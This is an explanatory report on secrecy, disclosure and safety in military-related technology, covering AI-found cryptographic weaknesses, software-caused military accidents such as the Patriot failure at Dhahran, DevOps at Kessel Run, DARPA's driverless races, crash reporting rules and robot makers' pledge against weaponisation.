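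The export-control exemption for fundamental research depends on openness, so a contract clause about publication can determine who may join a laboratory. Suppose a company pays a university to develop a walking robot. The engineers can normally share the work with a foreign student if they are free to publish everything. But if the contract lets the company veto their papers, the project may no longer count as fundamental research, and the university may need an export licence before the student can see a controlled design.

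University work on AI and robotics falls under these same general rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect tighter rules, including publication blackouts and travel restrictions on AI researchers, because civilian advances in AI are unusually easy to adapt for military use. Export controls on AI hardware already exist, but the new limits on papers and algorithms are still a forecast.

### The weaknesses withheld in December 2026

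AI companies now face a choice like the one cryptographers faced in the 1970s. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks found with its model Claude (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and the other was on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected a system in use.

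The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing within hours whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check, because even a machine-checked proof may need experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. Publishing the HAWK attack improved safety by exposing a flaw before anyone relied on the scheme.

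On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

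The case for withholding the methods is strong, because organisations can't quickly patch a mathematical flaw in their cryptography and have to replace the cryptography itself. Both companies expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Full publication in December would have given attackers a head start of months over most defenders.

Secrecy does harm here too, because a bank can't tell from the statement which of its systems to replace first, and cryptographers without access to the methods can't test whether the new standards avoid the same weaknesses. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the government's notices on 2 December were hard to reconcile. In a notice of its own, the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.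 In a joint notice, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both may be true if the danger is serious but not imminent, though outsiders have little means of judging.

The companies wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could as well. Secrecy is therefore more likely to delay adversaries than to provide lasting protection.

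How much a delay in publication helps depends on what defenders do in that time. The order on Davida's device gave them no extra time, because the material was already public. The wartime orders kept inventions out of print for years, but Gross's results suggest that longer secrecy did more harm to later invention. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing their methods. Once most users have replaced the affected cryptography, attackers would gain much less from publication, although they might still be able to read old messages they had stored. Outside cryptographers could then use the published methods to test the replacements.

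## Military software accidents and the adoption of commercial development methods

Secrecy can keep outside experts from finding a fault. Faults in military software have also survived because the operators who noticed them had little contact with the programmers who could fix them. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that this separation contributes to accidents. He wants the armed forces to work more like commercial software teams, which release software in small steps and revise it based on user feedback.

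### Three explanations of military accidents

Normal accidents theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984, holds that accidents are unavoidable in some systems. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Fast-spreading trouble calls for central control, but often only the people on the spot understand a complex system well enough to fix it. One unforeseen interaction came in 1979, when American warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after data from a training tape entered the system just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed.

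Supporters of high reliability organisations theory are more hopeful. They studied organisations that run dangerous equipment with few accidents, such as the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and credit a strong safety culture in which leaders defer to experienced operators, staff learn from failures, and operators may bypass a procedure when safety requires it. But even organisations of this kind can be careless about software. For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), researchers interviewed 10 engineers at a national space research centre and five at other high-reliability organisations. They found that the engineers learned from failures informally and inconsistently, and that knowledge was lost when colleagues left.

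Ding objects that scholars who apply these theories to military software start their analysis too late, once the system is in service. His "software development lifecycle theory" starts when officials write the requirements and a contractor designs the software, which may be decades before an accident. Military programmes have usually followed a waterfall model, completing requirements, design, development, testing and deployment in that order. Operators see the product near the end. By then its screens may be confusing, its designers may have misjudged how troops would use it, and known faults may be too expensive to fix.

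An investigator would look for different evidence under each theory. An unlikely combination of events suggests a normal accident, and a poorly trained crew suggests an unreliable organisation. The best evidence for Ding's theory would be a fault that people already knew about and that better training could not have overcome.

### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery there never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a rounding error.

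After detecting a missile, the Patriot's radar predicted where it would appear next and searched only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software converted the count to seconds, in effect multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 repeats forever (0.000110011...), as one third does in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits, so each tenth of a second was about 95 billionths of a second too short.

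An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. GAO's figures for how far this moved the window imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
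| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could not track a Scud once the radar's tracking window had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours of running. That shift was 137 metres, so the window was about 275 metres wide. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and its window was off by about two and a half times its own width.

The error mattered much less in the Patriot's original role. The Army had designed the system to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft, which flew less than half as fast as a Scud, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the batteries generally stayed in one place.

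Israeli crews found the problem because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders, fearing the devices might shut the system down. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, without saying how long. Officials had not used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit, and they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

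Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have been enough to control the error, though not to guarantee an interception. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), the Army's main documents did not support its claim that the Patriot had succeeded against 70% of Scuds.

Ding argues persuasively that this was no "normal" accident, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. His argument that a better Army culture could not have prevented it is less convincing. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so it was not waiting for the end of a long development cycle. It failed to warn clearly about a known fault, and an organisation devoted to learning from failures might have done so. Ding says the Army did not make the upgrade a priority, whereas officials told GAO that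 the delay came from arranging transport in wartime.

### What crews knew and what their screens hid

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and matches weapons to targets, had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

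Aegis had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. During combat, operators had to work this out by comparing altitude readings from different times, either in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He told Ding that he had argued for such an indicator until he was "literally screaming at my boss". RCA's managers objected that the screen had little room, that operators might face too much information, and that the radar's beam could make the calculation unreliable. Jaffe's supervisor also said the Navy had never asked for it. By Jaffe's account, the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours, and sent senior officers who had never operated such systems.

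Jaffe gave this interview in 2023, nearly half a century after the argument, but older evidence also points to weak contact with users. Government auditors who examined Aegis testing found that crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks. The auditors finished their interviews in March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight can't have shaped what people told them.

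Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who reconstructed the events, offers a rival explanation for the mistaken report. Dotterway suggests that the computer gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who looked up the old number would have seen a descending plane. This resembles a normal accident, although Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the risk and made the system alert operators to the change. If Dotterway is right, Jaffe's indicator might not have helped, because it would have correctly shown the Navy aircraft descending.

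In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Here the users knew of the danger. Training exercises had shown that the Patriot was poor at recognising friendly aircraft, and pilots were afraid to fly near it. Operational testing had revealed that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile homing on its radar, but nobody corrected this fault or taught operators about it. A Pentagon task force wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that the identification problem had never received a robust fix.

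John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, blames the acquisition process. Raytheon, the main contractor, left user evaluation until development was nearly complete, when changing the basic design was difficult and expensive. This is Ding's strongest case, because tests found a fault but the programme did not fix it. Better training might have helped a little, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide. The F/A-18 case fits normal accidents theory better. When several Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, a problem that would have been hard to discover during development.

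The destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten of its sailors died. About an hour earlier, its captain had switched the navigation system to backup mode. He often used this mode, partly because he could not understand some of the system's automatic functions. Backup mode removed safeguards and let crew members at different stations take over the steering, and they became confused about which station controlled which propeller. High reliability theorists generally want experienced operators to be free to work around a system, but this workaround increased the danger.

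Operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to interpret. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own experts on human factors, the study of how people use equipment. Accident investigators concluded that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, but they also found that the crew was acutely fatigued and poorly trained on the system.

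The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision. The crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles. Ding sees no evidence that users will take part in the redesign, although the throttles match the preference they expressed in the survey.

### Kessel Run and the Kabul airlift

Ding contrasts these accidents with the work of Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that adopted a commercial practice called DevOps, in which one team writes, runs and repairs the software. Its commander, Colonel Brian Beachkofski, recounts its history in *Making the Kessel Run* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2022). In 2006 the Air Force set requirements for new software to plan air operations. Ten years later the contractors had delivered no code for use in the field, and the estimated development cost had risen from $374 million to $745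 million. Airmen at an American base in Qatar were planning refuelling flights with magnets on a whiteboard.

Programmers worked with the airmen and had a replacement for the whiteboard in use within four months. It cut an eight-hour job for six people to three hours. By 2022 Kessel Run was deploying new code every 3.3 hours on average. A finished change took about eight hours to reach users, largely because staff had to copy it onto CDs and scan it again to move it onto classified networks. Secrecy therefore slowed repairs even when no one was withholding information about a fault.

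In August 2021 military planners used SlapShot, a Kessel Run program, to schedule evacuation flights from Kabul. The number of missions grew tenfold within days, and on 24 August the program stopped loading. (*Kessel Run's SlapShot saves lives*, by Kessel Run press officer Coleman, dates the outage to 23 August.) Engineers in Boston added computing capacity and divided the missions into smaller groups on the screen. They tried changes on a test copy while liaison officers relayed what users needed. The program crashed completely during the repair but was working again after about 12 hours. Coleman reports that loading times fell from between three and six minutes to about three seconds.

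Kessel Run had known that SlapShot could not handle so many missions, but had put off the fix until the following summer. Commercial methods made it possible to repair the fault in half a day, although they had not kept this known fault from reaching users. The Army took 15 days to get corrected software to Dhahran after receiving the Israeli data, though a planning program is also easier to update than a missile battery in a war zone.

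Evidence that SlapShot made the airlift safer is thin. Roza (2023) reports in *How airmen used a single Google Doc to save thousands of lives* that airmen at Kabul airport managed landing slots in a shared Google document. They had no radar, and several aircraft received automatic warnings of an imminent collision. The warnings stopped after a technician repaired a longer-range radio in a Humvee, which let controllers talk to pilots up to 50 miles away and mark their positions on a sheet of paper taped to the windshield. The military used Google's civilian software unchanged, but Kessel Run's methods did not produce it.

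Ding also quotes Greg Guillot, the general in charge, calling Kessel Run's software a "reliable, adaptable tool". But in the U.S. Air Force's *Kessel Run's C2IMERA used during Afghan evacuation*, Guillot is describing C2IMERA, a different program from the one that failed. He separately praised the SlapShot team's speed.

Ding acknowledges that the benefits came from one mission rather than years of use. He adds that a failure could have left an aircraft without refuelling support and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. Such a failure would have been serious, but SlapShot did not control a weapon, so we can learn little from its success about how to develop software for weapons.

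### What the cases leave open

Ding chose the three main accidents because the rival theories were already popular explanations of them. This makes the accidents a demanding test of whether his theory adds anything, but they can't show how often each development method leads to accidents. If, hypothetically, contractors built 90% of military systems by the waterfall model and the method had no effect on safety, three randomly chosen accidents would all involve waterfall systems 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A fair comparison would need accident rates for both methods, including systems that never had an accident.

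The development problems seem to have been common. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that ill-defined requirements and flawed testing recurred across defence programmes, but it linked them to delays, extra cost and poor performance rather than to accidents.

A more recent shootdown is hard to assign to one theory. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. Both crew members ejected. The official investigation, as reported in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft and the data link between ships and jets had been failing for weeks. The strike group had done almost nothing about the identification faults. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists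 out-of-date identification data and missing displays among the faults.

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup among the crew and poor cohesion, and does not mention the failing equipment. This supports Ding's complaint that official accounts focus on crews and neglect the systems they use. He found that the 153-page report on the Vincennes mentioned the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA. But high reliability theorists also warn about commanders who tolerate known faults. The Navy redacted many of the Gettysburg investigation's conclusions, so outsiders can't tell how much design, maintenance and training each contributed.

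Frequent updates create a different problem, because software can change faster than independent testers can examine it. According to DOT&E's *AOC-WS*, a limited security test of Kessel Run in August 2020, a year before the airlift, found good processes and some risks. The Air Force put off full operational testing until the new software could replace the old system. DOT&E's *Air Operations Center* shows that by 2024 the Air Force had still held no dedicated operational test of the new software and had no approved strategy for one. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the software was effective or could survive a cyberattack. The Air Force had also not reported reliability data, a long-standing requirement, so nobody could calculate a failure rate to compare with older systems.

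Operators are good at noticing a confusing screen, but they may miss a security hole or an error that builds up slowly. A crew trying out the Patriot for an afternoon would probably have missed the clock error. After Dhahran, the Army ran an endurance test to look for similar problems.

Schmidt, Guertin and Robert warn in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the pace of delivery is exceeding what an acquisition system designed around hardware can handle. For Kessel Run's software, DOT&E called for frequent observation by independent testers, but it required a dedicated annual operational test only for the older system that the software is meant to replace. Even observation needs staff, and the Pentagon has since cut independent testing.

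Ding doubts that constant updates suit nuclear command and control, where developers may need to fix the requirements in advance. He is also sceptical of the Pentagon's enthusiasm for commercial methods, which it often justifies by efficiency rather than safety. His accident cases mainly support involving operators early, and a programme can do that without sending new code straight into service. For example, programmers could revise a weapon's display every week with its future crew, then freeze one version for independent testers to check before anyone uses it in combat.

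## Factory automation, self-driving vehicles and mobile robots

Ding wants the people who will operate a weapon to have a say in its design. Decades earlier, the historian David Noble made a similar case about factories, arguing that when the US Air Force paid to automate metal cutting in the 1950s, it helped take control of the work away from skilled machinists.

### Numerical control on the shop floor

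A numerically controlled machine tool follows coordinates from a punched tape, so no machinist has to guide the cutter. The early machines approximated curves with short straight cuts. On a curve of radius *R*, the middle of a cut of length *L* deviates from the true curve by about *L*²/8*R*. To shape a curve with a radius of 1 metre to within 0.01 mm, each cut can be about 9 mm long, and a quarter circle takes about 176 of them. For the complicated parts of a jet aircraft, programmers in an office had to calculate the coordinates with a computer.

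Starting in 1949, the Air Force funded the development of numerically controlled machine tools, much of it at MIT. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* puts military spending on development alone at $62 million. Small private firms found the machines too expensive, so the Air Force created a market by buying more than 100 of them for its contractors' factories. It also paid the contractors to learn to use them.

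General Electric had invented a simpler method in 1946–47. The machine recorded the movements while a machinist made the first part by hand, then replayed them to make copies. According to Noble, managers saw the continued need for a machinist to make the recording as a defect. General Electric had suffered the largest strike in its history in 1946. Noble concludes that companies rejected equally promising methods because these left skilled workers in control of production. Earl Lundgren, a sociologist who surveyed larger machine shops in the late 1960s, found that planning and control had moved from the shop floor to the office.

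Noble's critics accepted much of his history but not his conclusion. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, wrote to the New York Review of Books that large bureaucratic plants held fewer than 10% of the installed machines and that most were in small job shops, where the effects were "not all that bleak". In the same exchange (Kuttner and Fallows), the journalist James Fallows praised Noble's research but was far less persuaded by his claim that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

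The two sides were partly describing different machines. By the 1980s a small computer on the machine let an operator edit a program at the workbench, which had been impractical in the 1950s. The Air Force also had a technical reason for its choice, because a recording can reproduce only shapes that a machinist can already cut. Noble's evidence shows fairly well that military funding determined which method survived. His evidence that the military cared who controlled the shop floor is weaker, since General Electric's managers had their own reasons to want that control.

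The dispute produced no evidence on worker safety. Automatic cutting may have kept hands away from blades, or it may have put less experienced people beside powerful machines. Injury records from the same shops before and after they bought the machines would help settle the question.

### DARPA's desert and city races

In 2000 Congress set a target for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without a crew by 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, tried to speed this up with prizes. It offered $1 million in 2004 and $2 million in 2005 to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across the desert within a time limit.

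Nobody could ride in a vehicle or steer it remotely. DARPA gave each team the route as a list of GPS coordinates about two hours before the start. Satellite positioning could keep a vehicle roughly on course, but the vehicle had to find rocks, ditches and the edge of the road with its own sensors. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, vehicles also had to obey California traffic law, park, and wait their turn at junctions with other robots and cars driven by professionals.

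DARPA required every vehicle to have a wireless emergency stop, with separate commands to pause the vehicle and shut it down. Staff followed each vehicle in a chase car and could trigger the stop. Vehicles also carried warning lights and a siren, and each had to pass a qualifying event before the final.

| Year | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | Carnegie Mellon, 7.4 miles |
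| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanford, 6 hours 54 minutes |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a former air base | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon, 4 hours 10 minutes |

The teams published a great deal. DARPA put their technical papers on its website, and the *Journal of Field Robotics* devoted special issues to the races. Sebastian Thrun and colleagues at Stanford explained in *Stanley* (2006) how their winning car coped with the short range of its lasers. The lasers detected obstacles up to about 22 metres ahead, which was enough to avoid them at 25 mph. A camera could see about 70 metres. The software learned what drivable ground looked like from the patch the lasers had already checked, then searched the camera image for similar ground. Stanley could drive faster if the road looked clear well ahead, and otherwise slowed to a speed at which the lasers were sufficient.

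The teams also published their failures. In the 2007 race, MIT's car cut in front of Cornell's, and the two collided at low speed. Engineers from both universities then wrote a joint paper, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (2008). They blamed errors in interpreting sensor data, a failure to anticipate what the other car would do, and route planning that gave too much weight to staying in lane and too little to keeping clear of other vehicles. A good safety culture should produce this kind of openness, and here it occurred in a competition funded by a military agency. However, the teams risked little by publishing, because nobody was hurt and neither university had a product to sell.

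The armed forces missed the target for 2015, but the races produced many of the leaders of a civilian industry. Google started its self-driving car project, which became Waymo, in 2009 under Thrun. It hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's team, who later co-founded the trucking company Aurora. Other veterans of the races co-founded Cruise, Nuro and Argo AI. David Hall, who had entered the desert races, developed a spinning laser sensor that most of the 2007 finishers used.

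Commercial competition, rather than any military rule, soon made these engineers more secretive. In 2017 Waymo sued Uber, accusing former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski of taking thousands of confidential files. Levandowski had entered a self-driving motorcycle in DARPA's desert races. The companies settled in 2018. Waymo has since released driving data and safety studies, so the industry has not stopped publishing altogether.

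The clearest official finding about safety culture in this industry also concerns a civilian project. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person supervising it was looking at a phone. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had an "inadequate safety culture", and the faults it listed were in how Uber assessed risks and oversaw its test operators. Uber had built the division partly by hiring dozens of people from a Carnegie Mellon robotics centre with a long record of defence research, but given those faults, that history is a poor explanation for the crash.

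### What a crash report contains, and who sees it

Since 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Its current order took effect in June 2025. Companies must report a serious crash within five days of learning of it, and they report other crashes of automated vehicles monthly. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the rules for serious crashes apply if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an air bag, among other triggers. The order covers only US roads that are open to the public.

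NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, which have several weaknesses. Two companies may report the same crash with different details, so NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts may exceed the number of crashes. Companies can also withhold parts of a report as confidential business information. The files do not give the distance each fleet has driven, so they can't be used on their own to calculate crash rates. For example, a company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with five crashes in 1 million, despite its higher total.

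The 2025 order also dropped the requirement to report a crash involving a driver assistance system, which a human must supervise, solely because the car was towed away. Consumer Reports objected that regulators should be strengthening the programme instead. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the order kept its basic structure, despite speculation that the government would repeal it. NHTSA eased the rules to reduce the burden on industry, not at the request of the armed forces.

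Some companies with self-driving vehicles on public roads also sell to the military. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, won an Army contract worth about $50 million in 2022 to adapt its system for reconnaissance vehicles. The U.S. Army has since chosen six vendors to provide autonomous vehicles that carry supplies to front-line infantry and bring back the wounded. They include Forterra, which has also worked on civilian buses and trucks, and Overland AI, whose founders came from a University of Washington team in a later DARPA programme. Breaking Defense reports that the Army wants "production-ready prototype" vehicles from each vendor.

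Suppose one of these companies tests the same truck on a Dallas street, where it hits a pedestrian, and on a closed Army range, where it hits a soldier. The company must report the Dallas crash to NHTSA, and the public will be able to find it in the agency's data files. NHTSA's reporting order does not cover the crash on the closed range. Federal vehicle safety standards also exempt vehicles that a manufacturer builds to a military contract and sells directly to the armed forces.

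The Army would still investigate the second crash. If the contract cites MIL-STD-882E, the company must also record the hazard in a log that the government can see. The armed forces keep safety investigations confidential so that witnesses will speak freely, though the public can sometimes obtain the results of a separate legal inquiry. The military engineers may therefore learn more about the accident than they would from NHTSA's short form. Other manufacturers, researchers and the people of Dallas would probably learn less, because the Pentagon publishes no equivalent crash files. Without such files, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's trucks are safer in one setting than the other.

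### iRobot leaves defence and Google declines it

Makers of smaller robots have often had to decide whether they wanted military customers. iRobot, which roboticists from MIT founded in 1990, had one early. DARPA funded the research behind its PackBot, a tracked robot with a camera and, in later versions, an arm. Troops in Afghanistan began using PackBots in 2002, the year iRobot launched its Roomba vacuum cleaner, and bomb disposal teams later used them to inspect suspected roadside bombs from a distance. Buying these robots had an obvious safety benefit, since they took the place of people beside the bombs.

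In 2016 iRobot agreed to sell its defence business to a private equity firm, Arlington Capital Partners, for up to $45 million, saying it wanted to concentrate on the home. An activist investor had been pressing it to do so. The business became Endeavor Robotics, and the sensor maker FLIR bought it three years later for $385 million. iRobot sold for commercial reasons, not in protest against war. The sale separated the engineers who built bomb-disposal robots from those who built vacuum cleaners, so any habits the two groups had shared could no longer spread as easily between them.

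Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013. The company had developed walking robots largely with DARPA's money, including one that carried loads for Marines. Google said it would honour the existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor. In 2015 the Marines shelved the load carrier, mainly because its noisy engine would have given away their position. Google sold Boston Dynamics to the Japanese company SoftBank in 2017, and the carmaker Hyundai took control in 2021.

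### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 six organisations promised not to arm their robots: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and China's Unitree. Private individuals had been attaching guns to robots they had bought and posting the results online. According to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), the group had held discussions over the previous year.

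The signatories promise not to weaponise "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that controls them, and not to support others who do. The promise does not rule out military customers, so a signatory can sell an army a robot that inspects pipes. The letter also says the group takes no issue with existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

The pledge does not bind customers; only the terms of sale or the law can do that. The copy published by Boston Dynamics promises only a careful review of customers' intended uses "when possible". Boston Dynamics prohibits weapons in its terms and has supported a Massachusetts bill that would restrict armed robots. The company also acknowledged that its commitment alone could not fully address the risks.

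Open Robotics has even less control over its users. It is best known for the Robot Operating System, free software that many laboratories and companies use to build robots. The software's open-source licences let anyone use the code for any purpose, so Open Robotics can't stop someone from downloading it to build a weapon, though it can refuse to help them. The US Army has supported a military version.

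Clearpath and ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of inspection robots, both signed *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, which ANYbotics has posted on its website. The pledge changed little for Clearpath, which had already promised in 2014 not to build autonomous weapons while continuing to supply military researchers. Rockwell Automation, an industrial firm, bought Clearpath in 2023. Neither Clearpath nor ANYbotics is publicly known to have armed a robot since signing. They might have behaved the same way without the pledge, because their customers are mainly factories, mines and energy companies.

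Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, illustrates this selection effect. Its first customer was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs. Michael Martina of Reuters reported in August 2026 that Ghost had shipped about 1,000 of its four-legged robots, mostly to military and government customers. Comparing Ghost with the signatories would mostly show differences in the customers they already had.

### Unitree's robots in military exercises

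Unitree is the signatory whose robots have most often appeared with weapons. In August 2022, before the pledge, a Russian exhibitor showed a Unitree Go1 robot with a rocket launcher on its back. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, Unitree said its products were only for civilian use and that it could not trace the robot, for which it blamed resellers.

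In May 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots in an exercise with Cambodian troops. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, describes a Chinese military video from April 2025 in which a robot fires a rifle mounted on its back and a close-up shows the logo of Unitree's Go2. That July a college in Chongqing held a military exercise with two armed Unitree robots, one of which fired a rocket. US Marines have also armed a Unitree robot, attaching a rocket launcher to a Go1 in autumn 2023.

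None of this proves that Unitree broke its pledge. The company says it does not sell to China's military, and in August 2025, according to ThreatBeat, it said that third parties had made all the military modifications. Its record on reviewing customers looks weaker. Kharon found that at least eight universities that bought from Unitree hold licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, that it was buying the robots for "weapon science and technology". Unitree or its reseller would probably have learned this if they had asked what the robots were for.

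Under its terms of sale, Unitree Robotics makes buyers promise not to use its robot dogs for "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests", but the clause does not specify whose security. A Chinese military laboratory could argue that its work protects national security and is therefore allowed, and Unitree reserves the final right to interpret the terms. A safety guide for the company's humanoids, Legit's *Varnostna Navodila Unitree Humanoids*, is stricter and prohibits all military applications.

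Chinese secrecy law makes it harder to check what Unitree knows. In March 2025 Beijing restricted what people may publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about how the army used its robots, it could not say so "without breaking the law". A company might therefore be unable to report misuse of its product.

Unitree also shows what can follow when a military agency publishes its research. From 2010 to 2020 the US Army funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories to improve robots. Martina reports that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania removed the heavy central gearbox from a walking robot in 2016 and put motors in its legs, which helped it sense the ground. MIT built on this work in its Mini Cheetah, which could do a backflip. Ben Katz, who helped develop the robot, described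 its motor units in a master's thesis. Within six months Chinese companies were selling copies online.

Katz told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree says it developed its motors independently, though its founder's thesis had credited MIT's pioneering work. Another MIT researcher, Joao Ramos, said Unitree copied the design but did the engineering needed for mass production. The copying broke no rules, because the Army had published the research to stimulate the field. In 2025 Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots.

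Secrecy might have slowed Unitree, but it would also have kept the designs from American companies and from the researchers who benefited from cheap motors. The American roboticists who spoke to Reuters asked for help with manufacturing, and none of them wanted such research kept secret.

The US government has restricted products rather than research papers. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which then had 188 names (Stan, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*, 2026). A month later the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots (AP, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026).

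### Humanoid makers and the armed forces

Agility Robotics, another signatory, now supplies a military programme. On 1 December 2026 the US Air Force awarded Asylon, which runs inspection drones and robot dogs, $1,999,698 to add Agility's humanoid Digit to its fleet at a maintenance depot in Georgia. Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026) points out that most of the work is on software that assigns jobs to robots. Inspecting aircraft does not break the pledge.

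The Robins depot project aims to have one person supervise at least five robots and to cut inspection time by up to 50%. Neither target measures how many cracks or loose panels the robots miss, which matters most to the aircraft's crew. An Asylon executive told South (2026), in *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections*, that a full manual inspection of a C-5 transport takes four to six weeks, so the robots could save a lot of time. Asylon visits the depot monthly to test radio coverage, battery life and software. To show that the change is safe, the Air Force could have robots and human inspectors examine the same aircraft separately, then compare the faults they find.

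The U.S. Army is exploring humanoid robots through a competition for commercial developers. The competition offered up to two prizes of $75,000 for complete robots and three of $30,000 for components, with up to $1.25 million for later contracts, according to the Army's *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*. Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, reports that the five winners include IHMC Robotics, which built a humanoid named Alex.

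Foundation, a San Francisco start-up that did not sign the pledge, wants to build humanoid soldiers. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026) reported trials of Foundation's armed Phantom robot with the US military and in Ukraine. In September, Tangermann's *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (2026) reported that the company had recently signed a $24 million Pentagon contract. But Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) found that federal records and experts contradict Foundation's claims about contracts and battlefield use.

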